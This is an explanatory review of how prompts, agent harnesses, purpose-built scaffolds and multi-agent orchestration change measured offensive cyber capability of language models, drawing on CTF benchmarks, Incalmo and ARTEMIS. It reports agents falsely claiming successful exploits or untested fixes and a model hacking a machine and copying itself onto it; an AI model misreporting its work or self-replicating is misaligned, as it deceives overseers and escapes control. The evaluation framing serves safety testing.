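# One-shot prompting and agent scaffolding in measuring the offensive cyber capability of language models

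## What is being compared: a prompt, an agent and an orchestrated system

Large language models can write and run code, and many of the skills used in programming are also useful for hacking. Developers and government institutes therefore test how well each new model can find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and move through a network. The result depends on the test setup as well as the model. One tester asks a question and grades the reply, while another gives the model a computer, security tools, hours of running time and other instances of the same model to work with. When a model fails a hacking test, it may lack the ability, or the setup may have failed to bring the ability out, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

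Evaluators use *elicitation* to mean everything a tester does to get a model to show what it can do: prompts, tools, surrounding software, budget and repeated attempts. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the main techniques. These include prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, and groups of model instances that criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times would have.

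An early case is Project Naptime, a Google effort to give a model the tools a human vulnerability researcher would use. A model had done poorly on a set of software flaws in an earlier evaluation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reports that, with these tools, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

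### What the tests contain

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are fragments of words. A *token budget* caps how many tokens a model may read and write in one attempt. An English word takes slightly more than one token on average, so a budget of 2.5 million tokens is roughly the length of twenty novels. An agent gets through a lot of text because every command it runs sends output back.

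The most common exercise is the *capture-the-flag task* (CTF), a self-contained puzzle in which the solver breaks into a small target to retrieve a hidden string. The target might be a practice website that keeps the string in a part of its database closed to visitors. Scoring is easy because the string is either right or wrong, but each task covers only a narrow set of skills. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps, such as gaining a foothold on an office computer, stealing a password and using it to get into a server. One range in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI acknowledges that such ranges have generally lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive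 Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working program or input that uses it. For example, a program has a vulnerability if it accepts a longer name than it has room to store. There is no exploit until someone builds an input that uses the overflow to do something useful to an attacker, such as taking control of the machine. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit.

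A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. An *N-day* is a flaw that became public some number of days ago and remains dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix. In an N-day test the model can start from a known flaw, while in a zero-day test it must also find the flaw. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit writing from known flaws. In a separate internal evaluation built on recently disclosed flaws, Astra also found and used two zero-days.

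### Four levels of elicitation

A language model takes in text and produces text. It does not run a persistent loop, so it is not an agent by itself, as Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. Software called a *scaffold* or *harness* supplies the loop. It passes the model a prompt, carries out the action specified in the model's reply, returns the result as new text, and repeats until the model finishes or the run reaches a limit. Some writers reserve "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for what operates during it, but Gertler and colleagues argue that the two overlap in practice. The harness does not include the model's weights or the target.

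Setups for hacking tests fall into four rough levels, from the least software to the most.

| Level | What the human supplies | What the software supplies | What the model must do itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer prompting | A question, with whatever material the answer needs | Nothing beyond passing text in and out | Produce the whole answer in one reply, with no chance to test it |
| Single-instruction run in a standard harness | One written goal and access to a target | The loop, a command line, file access, memory management, a stopping rule | Plan, choose or write tools, read the results, recover from errors |
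| Scaffold built for cyber work | A goal, plus the expertise that went into the scaffold | The same, with security tools and often procedures and checks specific to hacking | Decide what to try, interpret specialised output, change course when a route fails |
| Several coordinated agents | A goal and usually a division of labour | Roles or stages, and channels through which instances share findings | Handle one part of the operation per instance, sometimes including planning for the others |

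Testing began with single answers. AISI, which has tracked cyber capability since 2023, started with "chat-based probing" before it moved to CTFs and then ranges. A model tested this way must answer without running its code, like a programmer writing a program on paper, so one misremembered command can make an otherwise sound answer fail.

A *standard harness* is a general-purpose scaffold that anyone can install, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, both made for programming. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes experiments close to this level. The command-line version of Codex, not adapted for the task, ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model anyone can download, and the model broke into a machine and set up a copy of itself there. As real setups often do, this one falls between two rows of the table. The researchers' instruction named the target's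 address, and their multi-agent configuration gave the copying to a separate sub-agent so that the main agent would not run out of room in its context, the text a model can take in at once.

Scaffolds for cyber work add domain knowledge. *Cochise* (2026) presents one for penetration testing, the authorised practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The scaffold structures work that the model would otherwise do free-form. Every action passes through it, so it can log each one and block those that are out of bounds. It also lets researchers run models from different vendors through one interface. Several of these functions help the researcher without improving the model's hacking ability, so a large scaffold does not necessarily explain a high score.

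Coordinating several agents requires *orchestration*, software that splits an operation into stages or roles and manages the instances that carry them out. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) isolates the effect of orchestration unusually well by keeping the model fixed and varying only the software around it. On 33 CTF challenges, the best single scaffold solved 15. Four different scaffolds working separately solved 17 between them, and scaffolds that posted their findings to a shared board solved 19. Two of the four extra solutions therefore came from pooling the results of separate runs, and the other two came with communication. A sample of 33 tasks is weak evidence for a general claim about orchestration.

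The division of work between the columns of the table also changes as models improve. *Cochise* raises the possibility that a model's own long-range reasoning will replace the explicit orchestration now needed. If so, effort spent on harnesses would bring only a temporary benefit.

"No orchestration needed" means that one agent managed without a team or a prearranged sequence of stages. That agent still had a harness, which gave it a command line, a way to see what its commands did, something to manage its memory and a rule for when to stop. Without these, the model can describe an attack but cannot carry one out. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes current capability as potent when scaffolded "but brittle unaided". Some of the figures behind that judgement go back to GPT-4, so newer models may be less brittle, but they would still need a harness to run commands.

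### The senses of "one-shot"

In machine learning, a "shot" is a worked example in the prompt. One-shot prompting gives the model one example before the real question, few-shot prompting gives several, and zero-shot prompting gives none. An agent that runs for hours with every available tool is therefore still "zero-shot" if its prompt contains no worked examples. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) count the few-shot results of 2020 among the advances that turned static models into systems that act.

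Elsewhere "one-shot" may mean one reply, as in single-answer prompting, or one attempt. Naptime's 71% is for one attempt, in which the model had tools and could take many steps. Evaluators often report results as pass@*k*, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks testers to document which such measure they used, because the choice changes what the score measures.

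Reports of "one-prompt" attacks usually use the term in another sense, to mean one instruction followed by a long stretch of autonomous work. In *The Agentic Attacker* (2026), for example, Mittelman, Soprin and colleagues at the security company Cato Networks gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a single high-level goal in a laboratory imitation of a company network. In the fastest successful run, the agent had administrator control of the whole network after 40 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine covered the study under the headline *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain, Researchers Claim* (2026).

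Besides the prompt, the agent had an external machine to attack from, the target's public address and a low-level login of the kind that phishing yields, according to CyberScoop's *Forget the model*. Cato's own harness added tools and operational context. The agent had no map of the network and no prescribed route, but giving one instruction to a purpose-built cyber system is still different from giving one to Codex.

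Mittelman and colleagues conclude that "the stack mattered more than the model" because better guidance, context and tools turned failed runs into successful ones without a change of model. They used GPT-5.5 and its security-focused variant GPT-5.5-Cyber, both among the strongest models of their time. The result is evidence that the setup around a strong model is important, but it does not show how much the same stack would help a weak one.

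The numbers of replies, instructions and attempts can vary independently, so a claim about "one-shot" hacking should specify all three. *Single-answer prompting* allows the model one reply. A *single-instruction run* gives it one instruction, and this is what most "one-prompt" claims about agents mean. A success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. "One-shot" can also mean that the prompt contains one worked example, which is separate from all three counts.

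### The elicitation gap

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it would do with better elicitation. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Anyone who saw only the lower figure would mistake a token limit for a lack of skill. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) traces the idea to AISI and two other testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, and concludes that a claim about a model's capability that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

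The size of the gap is less clear for recent models. Programming tests offer the most comparisons, but their results conflict. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 mobile-app tasks in one harness and 12% in another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores from other coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6% across three harnesses, while the older GPT-4o ranges from 23.2% to 38.8%. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the runs in the first did not have matched computing budgets and the narrow range in the second mixes two versions of Opus. A plausible explanation is that the harness matters less on tasks a model can mostly do anyway and a great deal at the edge of its ability, which is where dangerous capabilities are tested.

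Evaluations can also overstate a model's capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns against crediting a model with a capability that actually came from a well-designed elicitation protocol. If a scaffold already contains the right procedure for an attack and the model only fills in the details, a success is weak evidence that the model could have worked out the procedure itself.

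The right amount of elicitation depends on the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants every model graded identically, but lets prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Judgements about danger depend on best performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort is an open question. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and a model's measured ability can rise after release even if the model does not change. AISI counts new agent frameworks among the reasons to test again.

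### What an attacker would have to supply

An attacker must build, buy or find whatever the tester supplied. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, in the expertise needed to write good prompts and judge the output, and in access to the computing power that multi-agent systems use. If a model can take over a network only inside a scaffold that specialists spent months on, access to the model alone gives a novice little *uplift*, meaning improvement over what the person could do without AI. If the same model succeeds from one plain instruction in a harness that anyone can install, the gap between novice and specialist is much smaller. Developers also consider the amount of human help when setting danger thresholds. OpenAI's highest cyber category, for example, includes a model that can produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems "without human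 intervention".

A case from June 2026 suggests that some attackers now need little skill of their own. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that an inexperienced hacker had breached 14 companies with those two products, though the hacker's inexperience showed in holes left in the work. The need for specialised software doesn't keep novices out for long either, because one person can build a scaffold that many can use. Landymore (2026), in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?*, describes ARTEX, a hacking agent already in use against companies and governments around the world.

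## From a single answer to a working loop: what tools and feedback add

A model that can reply only once has to guess any details missing from the prompt, such as file names or the software version on the target. An agent can find these details by running commands, because the harness returns the output of each command before the model chooses the next one. Each command and its result make up one turn.

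*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) measured what this loop adds in ordinary programming. It tested several models on the same tasks with a single reply and with up to ten turns. With the extra turns, GPT-4's success rate rose from 9.1% to 73.7% on database questions and from 34.0% to 48.5% on Linux command-line tasks. Part of the database gain came from being able to look up how the tables were laid out, which a model with one reply had to guess. But models also benefited from extra turns when they had the full layout from the start.

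The experiment favored the loop in one respect, because a run stopped as soon as the grader confirmed a correct answer and the model never had to judge whether it had finished. The gain from feedback also depended heavily on the model. Google's text-bison-001 improved only from 11.5% to 12.9% on the database questions.

### What feedback repairs

Malformed commands are the easiest failures to repair, because the error message usually points to the problem. A wrong guess about the target is also easy to correct if the model can list a directory or request a page. A model that has written an exploit can run it and check whether it returns the flag.

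All of this depends on informative output. A failed exploit often produces nothing, or sends the agent back to a login page, and the model can't tell whether its whole idea was wrong or only one character. Feedback also doesn't supply understanding that the model lacks. In *InterCode*, success rates levelled off in the later turns, when models repeated earlier commands or did not recognise that a line of reasoning had failed.

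The benefit therefore varies with the type of task. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) compares results across several CTF benchmarks and concludes that agent harnesses raise scores in every category, most in web hacking and least in cryptography that needs new mathematics. An agent can learn from a website's response to each attempt, but access to a command line doesn't give it the mathematical idea it needs.

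A loop also lets the model check its work but doesn't force it to. In ReAct, a common prompting strategy, the model writes out its reasoning before each command. In *InterCode*, ReAct raised GPT-3.5's database score from 47.3% to 58.7% but lowered its command-line score from 46.5% to 20.5%. The ReAct runs ended when the model decided it was done, without waiting for the grader. They were shorter on average on the command-line tasks, so stopping too early may explain some of the drop.

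### Four scores on InterCode-CTF

Later in 2023 the same group applied the loop to hacking. In *Language Agents as Hackers*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues collected 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and gave GPT-4 ten turns on each. It solved 40, all in fewer than five turns. When a first approach failed, GPT-4 tended to repeat its commands with small changes. The researchers concluded that it had some security knowledge but "a clear gap in its ability to translate such information to actions".

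Google's early results also looked modest. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the first Gemini models, with access to a command line, could solve entry-level challenges but struggled with tasks that needed longer exploration and planning. In a Google DeepMind test published in March 2024, Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks, or 29%. That September, an agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 after its developers added interactive tools, such as a debugger that stays open between commands. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compares both figures with its own December 2024 result of 81 of 85, or 95%.

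Turtayev and colleagues at the research group Palisade used no interactive tools. They started from an agent modelled on the original one, which could see only its last five commands and 500 characters of each result. They gave it the full history and longer results, installed software that the model had been trying to use, made it return commands in a fixed format and raised the turn limit from 10 to 30. GPT-4o worked through the tasks using ReAct, with one planning step by a stronger model, o1-preview. The agent had five attempts at each task, each from a clean start.

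Palisade Research concluded that the benchmark had seemed hard "due to the lack of effective elicitation strategies". It warned that attackers who found better methods could already be using abilities that evaluators had missed.

The rise from 29% to 95% is poor evidence for that conclusion, because too much else changed. Turtayev and colleagues tested only OpenAI models, so their results don't show how Gemini 1.0 would have done in their setup. They also excluded 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. If all 15 counted as failures, their score would be 81%, still above EnIGMA's. Repeated attempts also helped. GPT-4 in the baseline agent solved 40 of the 85 tasks with one attempt and 53 with ten.

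A comparison within the paper is much more convincing. With the baseline agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. With the improved agent, which also used GPT-4o for planning, it solved 79 of the same tasks in five attempts, 36 more than with the baseline agent in ten. The claim about weak elicitation therefore holds, at least for GPT-4o.

"Prompting" is too narrow a name for what made the difference, though. The researchers undid their changes one at a time to see what each was worth:

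| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o does the planning instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No additional software | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original way of reading the model's commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, in place of GPT-4o | 71 |

The two largest losses came from a weaker model and from command formatting, which has little to do with hacking skill. The researchers regard ReAct as their most important improvement, but none of these tests removed ReAct or reduced the number of attempts, so we can't tell from the table how much either contributed. They also suspected that the models had seen some of the solutions in training, but a test for this was inconclusive.

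### What happened to the benchmarks

When models score 95% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, so testers moved to harder tasks. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) has 40 professional-level challenges. When it came out, the best models solved only those that human teams had finished within 11 minutes. Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Irregular also keeps private tasks that are unlikely to have appeared in models' training data. On the hardest of these, success rates were near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn.

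Irregular attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, training data and scaffolds. Its measurements used different scaffolds as well as different models, so, like the four InterCode-CTF scores, they can't separate these causes.

A high score in one setup doesn't always carry over to another. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in a single harness with a limit of $3 per attempt. The median model recovered the flag in 79% of InterCode-CTF runs but only 36% of Cybench runs. Earlier models had scored higher on both benchmarks in other evaluations, although some of the high Cybench scores cover only part of the benchmark. In one Cybench run the paper describes, the agent could not connect to its target.

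### How much prompting strategy still adds

Most of Palisade's gain came from several changes made together. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of prompting by keeping the harness and tools fixed. It tests nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. The test set has 27 picoCTF challenges and 61 harder ones from the NYU-CTF collection.

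Four of the models worked under four prompting strategies. One was the harness's default prompt. Another, the "ledger", told the model to keep a running list of established facts and open hypotheses. The others were ReAct and Reflexion, in which the model criticises a failed try and uses the criticism in the next one. On the picoCTF challenges the choice hardly mattered, with average solve rates between 85.2% and 88.0%. On NYU-CTF it mattered more:

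| Model | Default prompt | Ledger | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.3% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 33.9% | 46.6% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 27.1% | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (a coding model, not the harness) | 27.6% | 31.0% | 36.2% | 31.6% |

Each model's best strategy beat the default prompt by seven to twelve points. Benkraouda and colleagues ran each combination of model and strategy only once per challenge, and seven points is about four challenges, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. ReAct helped all four models, while the ledger hurt two of them. The choice of model made a larger difference, as Opus 4.7 and Codex were 21 points apart under the default prompt. GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-5 with all four strategies.

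These effects are much smaller than the jump in Palisade's experiment, probably because the default agent in *Reveree* already had good tools and a separate planner, so the strategies only changed how the model reasoned inside a working loop. Palisade's baseline agent had truncated output and missing software.

Where ReAct and Reflexion helped, they seem to have done so by changing how agents used feedback. Agents checked a candidate answer in 13% of runs with ReAct and 15% with Reflexion, compared with 3% with the default prompt. They also restarted their analysis of the program about once per run instead of three times. Successful runs in general moved from reading the program to writing code that would solve it, while failed runs repeated commands and went back over the same material.

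Benkraouda and colleagues also looked for where failed runs went wrong. On NYU-CTF, the models recognised the program's central algorithm in 76% of successful runs, compared with 46% of failed ones. A larger budget, more rounds of planning or an instruction to keep going rescued only 10% to 15% of the failures they targeted. The researchers take this as a sign that the models lacked competence rather than resources. But the budget rose only from $3 to $5 per challenge, which is a weak test of what a determined attacker could achieve by spending more.

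### Knowing the flaw and failing to exploit it

In tests on websites, models more often got stuck after finding the flaw. Koyalwar's *Watching Agents Work* describes a 2026 experiment at the security company ProjectDiscovery in which general-purpose models received a website to attack and almost no guidance. Koyalwar read 54 failed runs by hand. In 46 of them, the model attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack. It failed to find the flaw in only one. In one run, the model named the correct flaw and technique three times in forty turns but did something else each time. In another, it found the right server name in a file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server.

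*From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) told three hacking systems which published flaw to use against each of 20 targets, so they did not have to search for one. Each system ran three times per target with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1. Of the 360 runs, 69 succeeded. In 81% of the failures, the system did not turn the known flaw into a working procedure, and in 67% it repeated something that had already failed. The systems claimed 132 successes, so almost half of the claims were wrong, even though the systems could have checked them.

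One of the systems, PentestGPT, relies on a person to run the commands the model proposes. With GPT-5.1, mistaken assumptions about the available software appeared in 29% of its failed runs, compared with 61% and 69% for the two systems that ran their own commands. Human help prevented many of these mistakes but did not solve the main problem, which was that the model could not get an exploit procedure right in 62% of PentestGPT's failed runs.

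*Reveree* attributes the difficulty to comprehension and these audits attribute it to execution, but the two explanations overlap. A model can recognise a familiar type of flaw, or get its name from the tester, without understanding how a particular program handles its input. In 39% of the failures that Yu and colleagues examined, the main obstacle was finding or confirming the part of the target where the flaw could be used, which is at least partly a problem of comprehension. A reverse-engineering puzzle usually offers no such label, so a lack of understanding shows up sooner.

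Some execution failures are faults in the test setup. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), the planning component recognised every task involving cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser. The agent still failed these tasks because its environment could not display pages like a browser. A tester who saw only the score would have concluded that the model couldn't handle this kind of flaw.

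Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 200 failed runs from five systems and estimated that better tools would fix 42% of the failures. As a check, they gave one system the tool documentation it lacked, and its score on a set of web tasks rose from 27% to 38%. The other 58% of failures had causes such as losing a password found earlier or committing too soon to one line of attack. Tooling mattered less on longer tasks. It accounted for 68% of failures on web tasks of one to three steps, but on a simulated company network that needed five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted regardless of tooling.

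Standard harnesses have similar problems. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) analyzes 200 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on tasks that involved both finding and repairing flaws. Some agents quit after a few failed ideas. Others tried arbitrary inputs without using the available feedback, or claimed to have fixed a flaw without testing the fix.

None of these audits can fully separate a missing ability from one that a particular run failed to bring out. Koyalwar tried two ways of making that distinction, and their results differed by a factor of about five. The audits also cover models that are no longer the strongest. In late 2025, Irregular found that models were good at individual commands but poor at maintaining a strategy over a long operation, and cautioned against assuming that this weakness would last. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, which requires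 a long chain of linked steps, so the gap between what models know and what they can carry out is probably much smaller in the best current models.

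## What purpose-built scaffolds add to a given model

A general-purpose harness leaves the model to plan an attack, write every command, keep track of what it has learned and judge whether it has succeeded. Models have often done these jobs badly in long runs. A purpose-built scaffold assigns some of these jobs to ordinary software or to separate instances of the model.

| What the scaffold supplies | Weakness it compensates for |
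|---|---|
| Planning: a component that picks the next goal and drops unpromising ones | Irrelevant work, or persistence with a failed idea |
| Division of labour: several instances, each with one part of the job | A context crowded with unrelated detail, and leads that nobody follows up |
| Translation: software that turns a goal into valid commands | Small errors in commands that make a sound plan fail |
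| Memory: a record of machines, passwords and results kept outside the model's context | Loss of earlier findings |
| Checking: a test of whether an attack had the claimed effect | Reports of successes that never happened |

*From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) reports that hacking agents of different designs all got stuck in loops, lost context and misused tools on complex tasks. Adding five functions, including coordination and error recovery, made them significantly more reliable, so these functions seem to matter more than the type of architecture. None of the models completed tasks that required real-time reactions.

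Some weaknesses, such as poor planning, remain even when agents have better tools. Deng and colleagues attribute the planning failures in their audit to agents not estimating how hard a line of attack will be as they pursue it. Their own system, PentestGPT v2, makes such estimates and took over four of the five machines in a simulated company network, compared with two for earlier systems. It also had stronger tools, so planning may not explain the whole gain.

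A scaffold's checks work best when they don't depend on the model's opinion. On general agent tasks, *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that agents' final checks often missed real errors when the agents had made up the criteria. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a scaffold for attacking web applications that counts an exploit as successful only if the scaffold observes the effect on the target. AnyPoC has a separate agent rerun each supposed demonstration of a flaw. According to the *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), a digest of new research, AnyPoC produced 1.3 times as many valid demonstrations as Claude Code and Codex and rejected 9.8 times as many false reports. The digest notes that the second ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many false reports the other two accepted.

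### Incalmo: a layer between the model and the network

The largest measured effect of a scaffold comes from attacks on whole networks. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. The attacker had to move from machine to machine until it could steal important files or take full control of important machines. One network was based on the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax.

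The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, first tried existing hacking systems on ten of the networks, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost every attempt failed. The best of these systems gave the model a command line and a prompt that the researchers wrote with a domain expert. Even with that system, 47% to 90% of the model's actions were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and the network. When the model chose a relevant step, it often got the commands wrong. Its context also filled up with low-level detail. In one run of 108 commands, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

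Incalmo handles most of this detail for the model. The model chooses a high-level task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional software carries it out. Other components record what has been found so far and work out which machines the attack could reach next.

Singer and colleagues then ran Sonnet 4 on all 40 networks in two setups, one with Incalmo and one with the command line and expert prompt. Each setup had five attempts per network, of up to 75 minutes each.

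| Networks, of 40, on which Sonnet 4 | Command line and expert prompt | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one key asset in at least one attempt | 3 | 37 |
| Reached at least one key asset in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Reached at least half of the key assets across its attempts | 0 | 21 |
| Reached every key asset across its attempts | 0 | 9 |

The first row is the main result, but it uses a lenient definition of success, since one stolen file in five attempts is enough. The other rows show that Incalmo was also much more reliable and thorough. Its successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

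Unlike most work on scaffolds, the study also tested Incalmo with parts removed. On ten of the networks, each model had one to five fewer successes without access to the records and the route-finding component. When the general tasks were replaced with 19 ready-made low-level actions, which mirrored the ones Incalmo itself used, none of the ten models succeeded on any network. Valid commands were therefore not enough, and the models also seem to have had trouble combining many small actions into a long attack.

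A further experiment had Sonnet 3.5 carry out the tasks as well as plan them, with at most ten interactions per task. It failed on all three networks tested when it replaced all the conventional software, but it could still succeed when it replaced certain components one at a time.

Singer and colleagues conclude that Incalmo's abstractions are "more critical than model size". With Incalmo, all ten models succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. Small models with Incalmo, such as Claude Haiku 3.5, together succeeded on nine networks, while larger models with only the command line and expert prompt succeeded on two. In the imitation of Equifax, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo extracted all the data from every database, but Sonnet 4 without it obtained only one file.

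The comparison is strong evidence that a small model with good software can beat a larger one without it. It is weaker evidence that model size matters little in general, because Incalmo does the technical work itself, which gives a stronger model fewer chances to outperform a weak one.

For the same reason, we can't treat the 37 successes as a measure of Sonnet 4's hidden ability. Anthropic compared several Claude models on one simulated network. Sonnet 3.5 with a command line stopped before it found the targets. With Incalmo, the model didn't need to know about the flaw or how to exploit it, because the toolkit supplied that information and carried out the exploit. The later Sonnet 4.5 recognised the vulnerable software without that help. Some of the hacking skill in an Incalmo run therefore comes from Incalmo's developers.

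An attacker could use the same software, so the distinction matters less for judging danger than for judging the model. It matters more whether the software works outside the laboratory. The 40 networks had no active defenders, and every attack relied on known flaws. In its account of an early version, tested on ten networks, Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of Incalmo's tools with those scenarios in mind. Threatening real networks would require new tools.

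### ARTEMIS on a live university network

A test on a real network supports that concern. Incalmo, running GPT-5, stalled in the early stages and found nothing. The test was part of *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025), a study by Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI. The study compared ten professionals with several AI systems on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work.

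The researchers entered six existing agents and their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once. The scaffold keeps notes and summarises progress so that work can resume with a fresh context. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

The scoring rewarded both difficulty and potential damage:

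$$S = \sum_i (D_i + E_i + W_i)$$

For each valid finding, *D* is the difficulty of detecting the flaw, *E* is the difficulty of exploiting it, and *W* is a severity weight from 1 to 8. If a participant confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, the formula used −0.2*E* in place of *E*. For example, taking over a server that still accepted its factory password earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points.

| Scaffold | Model | Valid findings | Score | Professionals outscored, of 10 |
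|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 5 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | 2 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 | 0 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | 0 |

In the version of ARTEMIS that placed second overall, the supervisor role rotated among five models from three companies, while Sonnet 4 ran the sub-agents. The best professional scored 111.4.

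The three GPT-5 rows give the fairest view of what the scaffold added. ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent, a simpler agent from the Cybench project, and 14.6 points more than Codex. But each score comes from one run, and the lead over Codex is about the number of points earned for one server with a default password. Luck is a less likely explanation for the lead over CyAgent.

Part of ARTEMIS's advantage came from running longer. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, whereas ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which the researchers scored the first ten. Keeping an agent working is one of the scaffold's functions, but it also gave ARTEMIS more model time. The full run cost $291 with GPT-5 and $944 with several models.

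Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two ARTEMIS versions to the strength of the models. That explanation doesn't fit well with the CyAgent results, where Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were only 4.2 points apart. The mixture of supervisors may have helped, or the better version may have had a lucky run. The researchers also report designing a second version of the scaffold after studying how one of the professionals had approached the network. If the second-placed run used that version, it benefited from a human attempt at the same target.

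Beating six existing agents is also less impressive than it sounds, because only Codex and the two CyAgent entries were serious competitors. Incalmo, Claude Code and MAPTA all scored zero. Claude Code and MAPTA did so because they refused the task, so their scores don't measure their ability.

On short tasks the scaffold made almost no difference. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They argue that ARTEMIS helps a model with planning and execution in a large environment, not with knowledge of security, and a self-contained puzzle requires little planning or execution of that kind. A scaffold that adds nothing on a CTF benchmark may therefore still add a lot on a network, and a tester who used only CTFs would miss that benefit.

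### What remains hard for a scaffolded agent

ARTEMIS missed several flaws that professionals had found. To see why, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of them, at five levels of detail, with up to two hours per level. With these hints, the agent found each flaw at least once. They concluded that its main difficulty was recognising where a vulnerability might be, rather than carrying out the attack.

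*Ulysses* reports a similar pattern. Its scaffold exploited 4 of 25 web applications unaided and 10 when the researchers told it where the flaw was. It still struggled with flaws that required a login or several steps.

These results seem to conflict with the ProjectDiscovery audit, in which models usually found the right flaw and then failed to exploit it. The targets were very different, since one website offers far fewer places to look than 8,000 machines. Scaffolding may also change what limits the agent, because once software handles part of the execution, the search for flaws accounts for more of the remaining failures. No experiment has tested this directly, and four flaws are a small sample.

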